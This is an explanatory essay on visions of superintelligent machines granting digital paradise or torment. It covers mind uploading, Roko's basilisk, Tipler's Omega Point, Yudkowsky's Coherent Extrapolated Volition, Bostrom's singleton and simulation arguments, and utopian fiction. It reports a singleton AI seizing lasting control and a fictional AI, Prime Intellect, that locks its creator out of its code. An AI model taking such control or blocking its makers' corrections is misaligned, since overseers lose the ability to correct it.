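# AI heavens and hells: visions of a superintelligence that grants paradise or torment, and the charge that AI risk is a religion

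## Minds as programs, simulated worlds and last things

Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a future machine powerful enough to give people a heaven or a hell. In the hopeful version, the machine copies human minds, perhaps including those of the dead, into computers and houses them in virtual worlds without illness, ageing or want. In the dark version, it keeps minds in the same sort of computer and torments them without end. The machine in both versions is a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined this as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. His definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

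Visions of AI heavens and hells have nineteenth-century forerunners. Most people who discuss these visions today are transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits, or members of the rationalist community, the network of writers and readers that grew around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2006 on.

Some people sincerely advocate a digital paradise. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, described simulated humans who live in virtual environments and run at different speeds. In the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes, he called the technology hypothetical but said he believed it was realistic. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, wrote that he would happily move into a computer by gradual steps if his biological life were becoming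 too slow. He also hoped, half in jest, that some later intelligence would reconstruct him from his writings to prove him wrong.

Hardly anyone recommends the torment. Its best-known version is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about an AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it. According to GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong site, Roko offered it as an objection to one proposed AI design, and LessWrong readers broadly rejected it. In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache worked out how a state might give an uploaded murderer a thousand-year sentence, then added a note saying that she did not advocate it.

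Neither picture follows from the claim that AI could be catastrophic. A superintelligence might kill everyone without creating a heaven or hell. It might also fill its computers with happy or miserable minds, regardless of what any of them had done. Evidence that AI is dangerous does very little to support the further claim that it would judge individuals.

### What both pictures assume

Four things have to be true before a machine can grant paradise or torment. One is that a mind is a pattern of activity that a computer could run like any other program. The proposed way to move a mind onto a computer is called mind uploading. Chalmers describes the version that many expect to come first, in which technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. If each simulated neuron gives the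 same output as the original for the same input, the whole model should act as the person did. It would be a digital mind, a term that also covers minds made from scratch.

Nobody knows how much detail such a copy needs. Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, signalling about 100 times a second at about five bits a signal, and estimated that a whole brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the computing needed to match the retina and got 10¹⁴, a thousand times lower. A more basic doubt is that neurons may do something no computation can reproduce. Chalmers grants that a perfect upload would then be impossible, but assumes otherwise so that he can discuss the questions that interest him.

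Even if the copy works, it also has to be you, or at least matter to you as your own future does. On the pattern view of identity, a person is a pattern, so a copy with your pattern is you. Chalmers gives one argument against this view and one for it.

Suppose a scanner reads Dave's brain without harming him, and a computer runs the resulting program. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps the house and the friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into him. Uploading that destroys the brain would then kill Dave and leave a replica.

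Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Losing 1 per cent does not seem to kill anyone, so Dave should still be there after a hundred months, when none of his biological brain remains. If he can survive the change over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over an hour, and it is then hard to say why he could not survive it in an instant.

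The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers leans towards survival, though he says he would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain. Other philosophers are divided too. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate out of new matter; 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling this survival, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling it death. Derek Parfit, whose work shaped the discussion, held that strict identity is the wrong thing to care about, and that a person can survive in the way that matters as two later people at once. On this view, a copy could matter as you would without strictly being you.

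The question is harder for the dead. Chalmers considers a superintelligence that rebuilds Einstein from surviving records such as writings, recordings and genetic material. An optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, and a pessimist that the machine had made someone very like him. The same doubt applies to punishment after death. If the copy is not you, no machine can punish you after you die, but that is only partly comforting because the copy would still suffer.

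Simulated people can suffer only if programs can feel. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it is made of. Chalmers observes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet but a simulated computer is a computer, and asks which of the two consciousness resembles. He argues for the computer by imagining that circuits replace a person's neurons one at a time, without ever changing the person's behaviour. If consciousness disappears along the way, either it vanishes with the replacement of a single neuron, which is hard to believe, or it fades while the person still insists, and apparently believes, that nothing is different. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that consciousness stays throughout. I find no experiment in his argument that could confirm this, and he does not claim to have one.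 He says that there is no "consciousness meter" and that the replacement could, logically, turn everyone into zombies.

Another doubt concerns the simulated surroundings. Hasselberger (2024), in *All Aboard for Virtual Utopia?*, starts from the observation that humans are embodied animals. If so, a life among simulated mountains may leave out much of what made real ones worth climbing. This objection weakens the idea of a simulated heaven more than that of a simulated hell, because a burn hurts even if the fire is simulated, while a person might find a virtual orchard hollow on learning that it was virtual.

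Finally, one system has to control enough computing power and other resources to decide everyone's fate. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a world order a singleton if it has a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine.

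The usual argument that AI could lead to a singleton builds on one made in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, which is also the starting point of Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The singularity is the supposed point at which this process changes human life beyond prediction. Bostrom's contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) describes a scenario in which the process takes weeks or even hours. Whoever gained a lead that quickly could stop everyone else from catching up.

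The process may also be slow and leave many systems of similar strength. Bostrom allowed for that, and noted that cryptography could make centralised control harder, but he thought an eventual singleton of some kind more likely than not. People can leave a badly run state, and its neighbours can overtake it or intervene. He warned that a bad singleton would have no neighbours and, with good enough surveillance, might last indefinitely.

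### A thousand years in a year

Writers speak of near-eternal bliss or torment because a program need not run at the speed of a brain. If a digital mind runs *s* times as fast as a biological one, then

experienced time = *s* × outside time.

A mind run as a program at 1,000 times normal speed would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. At a million times normal speed, it would experience them in less than nine hours. Roache took the second figure from Bostrom and applied it to prisons, where a convict could serve a 1,000-year sentence within a day at little cost to the taxpayer. She doubted that philosophers would ever settle the questions about identity well enough for a court to rely on the method.

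Running a mind faster takes proportionally more computing power. On the two estimates of the brain's capacity given above, a single mind at a thousand times normal speed would need between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ operations a second. The largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s manage around 10¹⁸, which falls inside that range, but no mind yet exists as a program that could run on them.

A very long time is not eternity. Bostrom cites the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. A machine of fixed size and energy therefore has a finite number of distinguishable states, and if it ran for ever it would have to start repeating them. Expanding into space would help only to a limited extent, because even at the speed of light the available volume grows only as the cube of time. A mind running a million times too fast for a billion years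 would live through 10¹⁵ years. Nobody could imagine the difference between that and eternity, but it is finite, which matters a good deal when people argue from the size of the stakes.

### The parts of an eschatology

An eschatology is a doctrine of last things, meaning the end of the present world, judgment and what follows. Most comparisons between AI and religion draw on Christianity, so its teaching is a convenient checklist.

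| Part | In Christian teaching | What would play that role in an AI picture |
|---|---|---|
| An end | The present world passes away | Machines end human control, or human life as people know it |
| A resurrection | The dead rise | A machine rebuilds people from preserved brains or records |
| A judge | Christ | A singleton that assesses people one by one |
| A verdict | Salvation or damnation | A rule that sorts people by what they did or believed |
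| A heaven | Eternal life with God | A perfect virtual world |
| A hell | Punishment of the damned | Simulated torment |
| A duty now | Faith and repentance | Work or money given to bring the machine about, or to stop it |

These parts can occur separately, even in religion. Buddhist texts describe hells that last for immense spans but end when the effects of a being's past deeds run out. Chalmers's rebuilt Einstein is resurrected without being judged. Roko's AI scenario includes a judge and a verdict, which most others lack. Apocalypticism, a word the religion scholar Robert Geraci has applied to hopes for AI, is narrower than the full list. It is the belief that the present order will soon end and give way to a transformed world.

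The duty is the part that most needs an argument, because it asks for sacrifices now in return for something distant and uncertain. Blaise Pascal supplied a famous one in the seventeenth century. He did not try to prove that God exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* reconstructs his reasoning, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome is finite. Let *p* be the probability that God exists. Then, so long as *p* is above zero,

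expected value of wagering for God = (∞ × *p*) + a finite amount = ∞,

while the expected value of wagering against God stays finite. One should therefore wager for God however small *p* is, and a person who cannot believe at will should take up the habits of believers until belief comes.

The best-known objection is that Pascal's God is only one possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a god who punishes those who wager for him, and "supreme pleasure machines" that give infinite reward whatever anyone believes. If these are also possible, an infinite prize no longer favours one wager over another.

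If the prize is finite, the expected gain depends on how probable it is. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10¹⁵ years of bliss gives an expected gain of about five minutes, while a one-in-a-million chance gives a billion years. A finite paradise can therefore still outweigh every ordinary concern, but only for someone prepared to defend the probability they assign to it.

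## Resurrection and paradise by technology, from the 1880s to 2004

The hope that science would raise the dead is older than the computer. One of its first great advocates was Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Christian and Moscow librarian who died in 1903. He taught that the living owe resurrection to everyone who has ever died. Each generation had taken the place of its parents, so he thought sons had to repay their fathers with life. He developed the idea in manuscripts from the last decades of the nineteenth century, which his followers published after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. He expected scientists to master the forces of nature, collect the scattered particles of the dead and put the bodies back together. People would also have to settle other planets, because the Earth could not hold so many generations at once.

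Some of Fedorov's ideas had precedents. Hughes (2012) notes in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that Condorcet, Franklin and Godwin all expected people to conquer death eventually, and that Diderot suggested in 1769 that brains might be taken apart and reconstituted later. But a cure for death would help only people who lived to see it. Fedorov wanted to resurrect everyone who had died before then, including the wicked. He read the biblical prophecies of a last judgment as a warning, and thought humanity could escape that judgment by taking up the common task. In his scheme, there would be a hell only if people failed in this very heavy duty.

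Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, was just as open about his religion. He thought that evolution tends towards more complex and conscious beings, and that human communications were weaving a layer of thought around the planet. He expected everything to converge eventually on a centre he called the Omega Point and identified with Christ. The Church kept his main books from being published until he died in 1955. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, reads him as expecting this planetary mind to leave humanity behind. Teilhard did not propose any engineering to bring this about, or any procedure for bringing back a particular dead person.

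### Rebuilding people from what they left behind

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described a way to resurrect the dead without God. He imagined archaeologists of the far future with superhuman intelligence and instruments that could measure buried objects atom by atom. From enough traces, he thought, they could reconstruct long-dead people at any stage of their lives. He also imagined a computer, built from matter as dense as a neutron star, that could model the whole surface of the Earth at the scale of atoms and run the model forwards or backwards. Moravec held the pattern view of identity, so for him the people in the model would be as real as anyone outside it, and they could join their descendants as uploaded minds.

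The difficulty is that people leave too few traces. A brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, by Bostrom's figures, so the archaeologists would need that many bits even if one bit were enough to describe each synapse. Someone who wrote ten million words would leave about 10⁸ bits of text, at ten bits a word. A complete genome adds less than 10¹⁰ bits, nearly all of which are the same in everybody. The archaeologists would have about one bit for every 50,000 they needed.

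This exaggerates the gap, because brains are not random. Someone who knew how French speakers' brains store French would not have to recover Voltaire's vocabulary one synapse at a time. But that kind of knowledge would supply only what Voltaire had in common with other people. A resurrection would also need his memories of things he never wrote about, and whatever made him Voltaire rather than a very good imitation.

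Moravec would reply that the missing information still exists, spread through the positions of atoms in the soil and the air. In principle, someone who knew the exact present state of a closed system could calculate its past, but the Earth is not a closed system. Light that bounced off a face in 1600 is now more than four hundred light years away, and nothing can overtake it. Small errors in measuring what remains would also grow as the calculation ran backwards. The simulator would find a huge number of pasts that all fitted the surviving evidence. Moravec allowed for this by letting the simulator make random choices at key points and produce different plausible histories.

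Moravec gave little reason why the machines would do any of this, except that it might be fun. His later book *Robot*, which Hughes quotes, describes a less friendly future. An entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", and others will use its space, materials and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec thought this fate might be routine for humans who stayed too long on Earth.

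### Tipler's Omega Point

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for the end of history and declared theology a branch of physics. He claimed to show that a computer at the end of time would resurrect the dead without needing any traces of them.

Tipler's argument requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse. In the early 1990s this seemed possible, since it appeared to depend on how much matter the universe contains, and nobody had measured that well. The argument also requires life to spread everywhere long before the collapse. Tipler proposed that self-copying probes would travel from star to star until intelligent machines controlled matter throughout the universe. Living bodies could not survive the heat of the final stages, but he thought that programs could.

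The machines would then have to steer the collapse. If the universe shrinks faster in one direction than in another, radiation heats up unevenly, and machines can draw power from the temperature difference, as a steam engine does. They could also repeatedly change which direction shrank fastest, so that signals kept crossing the whole universe and it continued to work as one computer.

As the end approached, the available energy would grow without limit, and so would the speed of computation. An infinite number of steps can fit into a finite time if the steps speed up enough. To see how, suppose that the universe ends at time *T*, and that at any earlier time *t* the machines perform *k*/(*T* − *t*) operations a second. Counting from a starting time *t*₀, the total is

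number of operations = *k* × ln[(*T* − *t*₀)/(*T* − *t*)],

which passes every finite number as *t* gets closer to *T*. Minds running on such machines would never experience a last moment, although very little time would be left outside. The Bekenstein bound does not rule this out, because Tipler's energy grows faster than his universe shrinks.

Tipler replaced Moravec's archaeology with unlimited computation. He used the Bekenstein bound to calculate that a human body can be in at most about 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ different states. For the whole visible universe, he put the number at 10 to the power 10¹²³. Both numbers are finite, and a computer with unlimited capacity can work through any finite list. It could therefore emulate every possible human being, meaning run an exact working copy of each, including everyone who has ever lived.

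Tipler's computer would also create every possible person who never lived. A library of all possible books would contain the lost plays of Sophocles along with every possible forgery of them, and a librarian who had only the books could not tell which were genuine. Similarly, you would wake up among people who differed from you by one childhood memory, and no one could tell from the simulations alone which of you had existed. On the pattern view this does not matter to you, since your own pattern is there. It matters more to anyone who hopes to meet a dead parent and wants to know that the person they meet is that parent.

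Tipler also argued that the machines would choose to resurrect people, because doing so would take a vanishingly small share of their resources and because beings who had cooperated across an entire universe would be altruistic. The machines would give the resurrected better bodies and simulated worlds suited to their wishes. In one notorious passage, he offered each man the most beautiful woman who could logically exist. He thought everlasting hell unlikely, and preferred a kind of purgatory in which flawed people would improve.

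His physics does not support that preference. A person's possible states include agony, so a machine that ran through all of them to raise the dead would create enormous suffering. If it picked only the pleasant ones, it would do so because of its motives, which cosmology does not address.

Most physicists who commented were unpersuaded. The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the book for *Nature* in 1994, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". One problem was that Tipler assumed life must survive until the end and worked back to what physics would have to be like. He concluded that the Higgs boson must have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts, but physicists at CERN found the particle in 2012 and measured its mass at about 125. The physicist David Deutsch was kinder in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He took the idea of unlimited computation in a collapsing universe seriously, but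 he did not accept that its inhabitants would have to want what Tipler wanted, or that anyone should call them God.

Then the collapse itself became doubtful. In 1998, two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were fainter than they should have been if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This meant the expansion was speeding up. If that continues, there will be no final collapse, no unlimited supply of energy from it and no Omega Point. Distant regions will also move permanently out of one another's reach, so no computer could span them all. Tipler answered that life would one day reverse the acceleration by destroying ordinary matter on a vast scale, which he thought would cancel the energy driving it. Few cosmologists have pursued this idea. Recent surveys have found tentative evidence that the acceleration is weakening, but that alone would not lead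 to a collapse.

### A giver that somebody designs

Fedorov expected human scientists to resurrect the dead, while Tipler expected this of whatever life would become after billions of years. In the 1990s, some transhumanists began to expect paradise from a superintelligence that programmers might build in their own lifetimes. Many of them belonged to the Extropians, a libertarian group formed in Southern California in the late 1980s. According to Hughes, the group hoped that tiny machines would soon let people live indefinitely and move their minds into artificial bodies.

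One of the younger people in this circle was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was seventeen in November 1996. In *Sites*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, which he thought would interest everyone on the planet. The essay was meant to show that people cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves, so there was no point in discussing life after the singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. In a later message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing *True Names*, by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, from a library, reading one sentence about history passing beyond human understanding, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

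This already implies that people have a duty to hurry towards superintelligence, and that duty rests on a good deal of trust. If nobody can comprehend what a superintelligence will do, it is hard to see how anyone could know why they should. Yudkowsky did not treat speculation as futile for long. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered what he called educated guesses about life after the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring the Singularity about, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000.

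Yudkowsky later said that at sixteen he had made a mistake about how morality worked, and had concluded that he needed only to build a powerful self-improving machine and let it run. He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated a machine's benevolence as something its designers had to produce, because they could not count on an AI to share human psychology.

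For a while, Yudkowsky imagined superintelligence as a kind of universal system administrator. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a pseudonymous blog post, says that in about 2001 he gave a talk to five people proposing a "Sysop", a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and stop rogue AIs. An opponent of the idea wrote this account more than twenty years after the talk, so its details may not be exact. But Yudkowsky confirmed in 2004 that he had once wanted to rule out even the slightest nonconsensual contact between people, and that he was no longer sure.

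### What humanity would want if it knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) changed his proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, arguing that programmers should have a superintelligence work out what humanity would want and act on that, rather than write their own moral principles into it.

Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A grants his request without helping him. His volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone. The AI is to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

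Yudkowsky named three ways the prediction could go wrong. "Spread" is how much a person's predicted wishes vary by chance, and "muddle" is how much they contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes immediately, so the distance there is short. If his predicted self wanted something he found incomprehensible, the distance would be long, and an AI should be much slower to act on it. It should still listen if that distant self said "stop", since a warning is safer to follow than a mysterious instruction.

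These ideas limit what the machine may give people. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want "emergency first aid" but would not want a machine to run people's lives or decide their future. The machine might set a few simple background rules, which people could learn and use as they now use the laws of nature. He noted that under the present rules people age, weaken and die, and he would like a different rule. A world without ageing is a large part of most people's idea of paradise, but in this version people would have to decide for themselves what to do there.

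He also thought that people should not treat the machine's conclusions as having moral authority, and that the machine should not argue with them or demand allegiance. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, it should fail visibly and shut down. Before starting it for good, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. They could switch the process off but were not to steer it. Critics would later liken the scheme to religion, although it had a human judge the machine.

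Yudkowsky insisted that nobody would be handing humanity over to "an external god", although he kept what he called Applied Theology in reserve in case CEV failed. In a post to the SL4 mailing list, he added that the AI, if it worked, would be humanity's wishes in operation rather than a separate being trying to satisfy them. Later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a good superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally disappears. He argued that if this is a god ruling over us, then the fact that people now age and die must be a malevolent god.

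This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines the AI as a monarch, but it is less reassuring about the AI's power. A system that can end ageing for the whole species is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, however unobtrusive it is, and its unobtrusiveness is mostly a prediction rather than a requirement of the design. Yudkowsky left the simple background rules out of the design because they were guesses and humanity might prefer something else. He first included the higher standard for positive action, but changed his mind within two days because such rules might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt. He left the correction in the published text.

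That leaves the wish of an extrapolated humanity, which Yudkowsky acknowledged could permit torture. In his example, only a fifth of people are kind, even after extrapolation. Selfishness would stop the rest from voting themselves into everlasting hell, but they might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. The vote would not hurt them, and the victims would not yet exist to vote against it. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write in a ban, because he thought a programmer who overrules humanity on one point has taken over the world. He added that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

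The refusal is consistent, but it leaves only the Last Judge to stop the machine from carrying out humanity's worst wishes. CEV neither requires nor forbids the AI to assess individuals or to reward the people who helped build it. Roko's 2010 argument concerned an AI built on such a plan.

### Simulators who may already exist

All these writers place whoever grants resurrection or paradise in the future. But if later civilizations can build something like Moravec's simulator, one of them may have built it already, and we may be living in it. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) turned that suspicion into an argument. He considered "posthuman" civilizations, which have most of the technology that physical law allows, and "ancestor-simulations", in which they re-create the entire mental history of people like their ancestors.

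Bostrom began by estimating the computation needed to simulate all human thought. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and a year has about 30 million seconds. Assuming that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, he put the total at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His figures multiply to about ten times that, but the difference matters little. A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10⁴² operations a second, enough to complete even the corrected upper figure in about fifteen millionths of a second. Simulating the surroundings adds less than one might expect, because the computer can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks.

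Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

*f*ₛᵢₘ = (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N*) / (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* + 1).

If one civilization in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand is interested, and each of those runs a billion simulations, the product is 1,000 and the fraction is about 99.9 per cent. Because *N* could be so large, at least one of three things must be true:

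1. Almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run many ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The third alternative implies that you are probably simulated only if you accept one more principle. If 99.9 per cent of people like you are in simulations, and you can't tell from your experience whether you are, you should be 99.9 per cent confident that you are. The argument also depends on simulated people being conscious, which Bostrom assumed.

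Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's confidence roughly evenly over the three alternatives, rather than conclude that we live in a simulation. He was arguing against the comfortable belief that our descendants will run ancestor-simulations but that we are not in one. In an early draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) calls a hope of this kind "the transhumanist dogma". In the published version, he calls it a "belief".

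Near the end of the paper, Bostrom compares the simulators to gods. They would have made the world we see, and they could break its laws and watch everything in it. They might themselves be simulated by more powerful beings. If no one can be sure of being unsimulated, Bostrom reasoned, then everyone has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria". An afterlife would be a real possibility. Even an unsimulated civilization would have a reason to behave well, since it could not know that it was unsimulated, and this would give all the simulated ones a further reason to do the same.

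Nothing in Bostrom's simulation argument shows that simulators care about morality. They might be historians who never interfere, or they might favour whoever is most entertaining. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since rival gods might reward different conduct. One explanation for the argument's second alternative, that advanced civilizations run few or no ancestor-simulations, is that they refuse to because the people inside would suffer. If so, the beings who care most about right and wrong are the least likely to be simulating us. Bostrom doubted this explanation, because most people think it good that the human race exists and because a ban would have to be enforced everywhere.

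His own conclusions were very modest. He wrote that people who learned they were simulated should go on planning as before, because ordinary observation of the world would still be the best way to learn how the simulators had set it up.

### Speed and safety as duties

In his 1996 slogan, Yudkowsky had called for speed without giving much of a reason. Bostrom (2003) gave one in *Astronomical Waste*, but then argued that safety was a far better goal. The paper is about what would be lost by reaching paradise late. Its paradise is a universe full of worthwhile lives, many of which could be digital, with no judge or resurrection.

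The estimate starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which Bostrom took to contain 10¹³ stars. If a civilization could draw 10⁴² operations a second from each star, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom offered a second, more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that programs can be people. It assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second, a hundred times the figure he used for everyone who has ever lived.

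So it seems that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should hurry. Bostrom's reply is that the resources will last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny share of them, while extinction wastes everything. Suppose that a civilization could flourish for *L* years. A delay of *d* years costs it a fraction *d*/*L* of the total. Raising its chance of getting there at all by an amount *r* gains a fraction *r*. The two balance when

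*d* = *r* × *L*.

If *L* is a billion years and *r* is one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years. This is on the scale of Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. No real proposal to slow a technology down would delay it nearly that long. So for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives, even a very small gain in safety justifies a very long delay.

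According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic wiki, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from delaying expansion into space, but later writers often use it for the loss from never expanding. The change makes sense, since Bostrom argued that people should worry about failing to expand.

Much of Bostrom's argument depends on counting people who may never exist. Many philosophers deny that anyone is wronged, or that anything is lost, when a happy person is never born. Others would ask how Bostrom knows that the lives would be happy. He called this a weak assumption, because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could surely make life bearable. But it might not choose to, and a badly run singleton could fill the same stars with misery. In that case, the more people there would be, the stronger the reason not to settle space.

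Bostrom also worked out what follows for people who care only about those who exist or will exist in any case. Fedorov's ancestors don't affect this calculation, because Bostrom thought that present actions could do little or nothing for the well-being of the dead. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive could survive until technology stopped ageing, they might gain billions of years of experience, and every year of delay takes that chance from some of them. On this view speed is also a duty. Someone who holds it has to weigh the people who will die of old age during a delay against the risk that haste will kill everyone.

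## Designing a virtual paradise, and how it could go wrong, 1994 to 2026

Bostrom's case for patience assumes that future lives would be good, and other writers have tried to describe them. Many wrote stories in which somebody gives a very powerful machine a well-meant instruction and the machine carries it out. A story can't show what a real machine would do, but its author has to decide how people spend an ordinary day, a detail that plans for paradise tend to leave out. A LessWrong post, *my favorite depiction of utopia*, recommends such stories to people who hope to create a utopia with superintelligence, so that they can think about where it might fall short.

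### A machine that could not let anyone die

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes a paradise that its designer never planned. Williams wrote it in 1994 and put it online in 2002, and it found readers through Kuro5hin and Slashdot, two websites popular with programmers, according to Fandom's transhumanism wiki. In the story, a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer, Prime Intellect, and gives it Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. It may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless they order it to harm someone. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

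Prime Intellect then discovers how to move matter at will. Lawrence sees the danger within minutes and tries to add three more rules. The machine accepts a ban on altering people without their permission, and another on reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a ban on changing people's surroundings without permission, because it is already busy with a more urgent task, keeping Caroline Hubert's heart beating in a nearby hospital. A nurse has accidentally given Caroline, who is 106, a fatal dose of morphine. Prime Intellect builds itself more hardware to help her better. It then learns that she is dying of old age, as everyone else eventually will, and the First Law obliges it to prevent those deaths too.

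Nearly six hundred years later, everyone lives in a simulated world where they can have almost anything they ask for. Each rule has gone wrong in a different way.

| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Prevent all harm to humans | Nobody can die for good, even if they want to. The machine also keeps four hundred inhabited alien worlds switched off, in case their people ever threaten humans. |
| Obey humans | Some people order it to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, and never do anything else again. |
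| Protect itself | The law gives its maker no right to correct it, and it has locked Lawrence out of its code. |
| Do not alter people without permission | People give permission for things they can never take back. |
| Do not read minds | It has to go by what people ask for, which may not be what they need. |

All five rules also depend on what counts as a human. Lawrence explains that Prime Intellect considers a mind human if it began in a human body and keeps wanting things. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the laws tell the machine to serve humans and it recognises humans as the beings it serves.

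In Williams's story, Prime Intellect divides the harm it expects from an action by the harm it expects from doing nothing, and must act if the result is below one. The ratio for undoing the whole arrangement is 4.6 when Caroline starts to argue with the machine. She says that people who stimulate their own pleasure centres are as good as dead, and that everyone will eventually try it given unlimited time, so the machine's paradise will kill more people than it saves. The ratio drops to 1.12. Lawrence agrees with her, which lowers it to 1.002, and then asks for the stimulation himself. The ratio falls to 0.999, and Prime Intellect breaks down.

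Caroline's argument is sound if the danger stays constant. If a person has a chance *p* of falling into the trap each year, then

chance of still being free after *n* years = (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With a yearly risk of one in a million, only about one person in 22,000 would still be free after ten million years. But the risk need not stay constant. If it were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, no more than 2 per cent of people would ever fall in. So an immortal society could survive a fatal temptation, provided that it kept getting better at avoiding it.

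Williams thought better engineering could have prevented much of the trouble. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he blamed Lawrence for building a machine that pursued people's immediate desires and had no ethical system of its own. He was less hopeful about preventing boredom. He had known card counters so skilled at blackjack that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He argued that "fun and happiness are states, but life is a process", and that people enjoy finishing a task because it changes them.

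Williams, in *Technical Background*, compared this with making a spear. A spear eventually breaks, so its maker always has a reason to make another and teach the children how. Prime Intellect, by contrast, is like a crane that puts up every building for us and never breaks. He added that he had not really agreed with this gloomy point when he wrote the novel, and that he did not want to join Lawrence and Caroline in the empty wilderness where they end up, apparently mortal again.

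### Why heaven sounds dull

Yudkowsky gave a more cheerful answer in a series of essays from late 2008 and early 2009 on what he called Fun Theory. A guide by the LessWrong user PeerInfinity lists its questions, which include how much fun there is in the universe and whether people will ever run out of it. His 2004 design, CEV, had left humanity to decide what paradise would contain, so these essays were only his own guesses. In one of them, *Serious Stories*, quoted in *how the ethisizer almost broke story*, he complains that every utopia so far has been "a place where you wouldn't actually want to live".

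His summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), blames this on people who imagine hearing the good news rather than living with it. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to learn that in heaven the streets are gold and he need never work again, but he might not be having much fun two months later. Yudkowsky also thought that believers fill heaven with things people ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns, and that nobody there is allowed to say it's boring.

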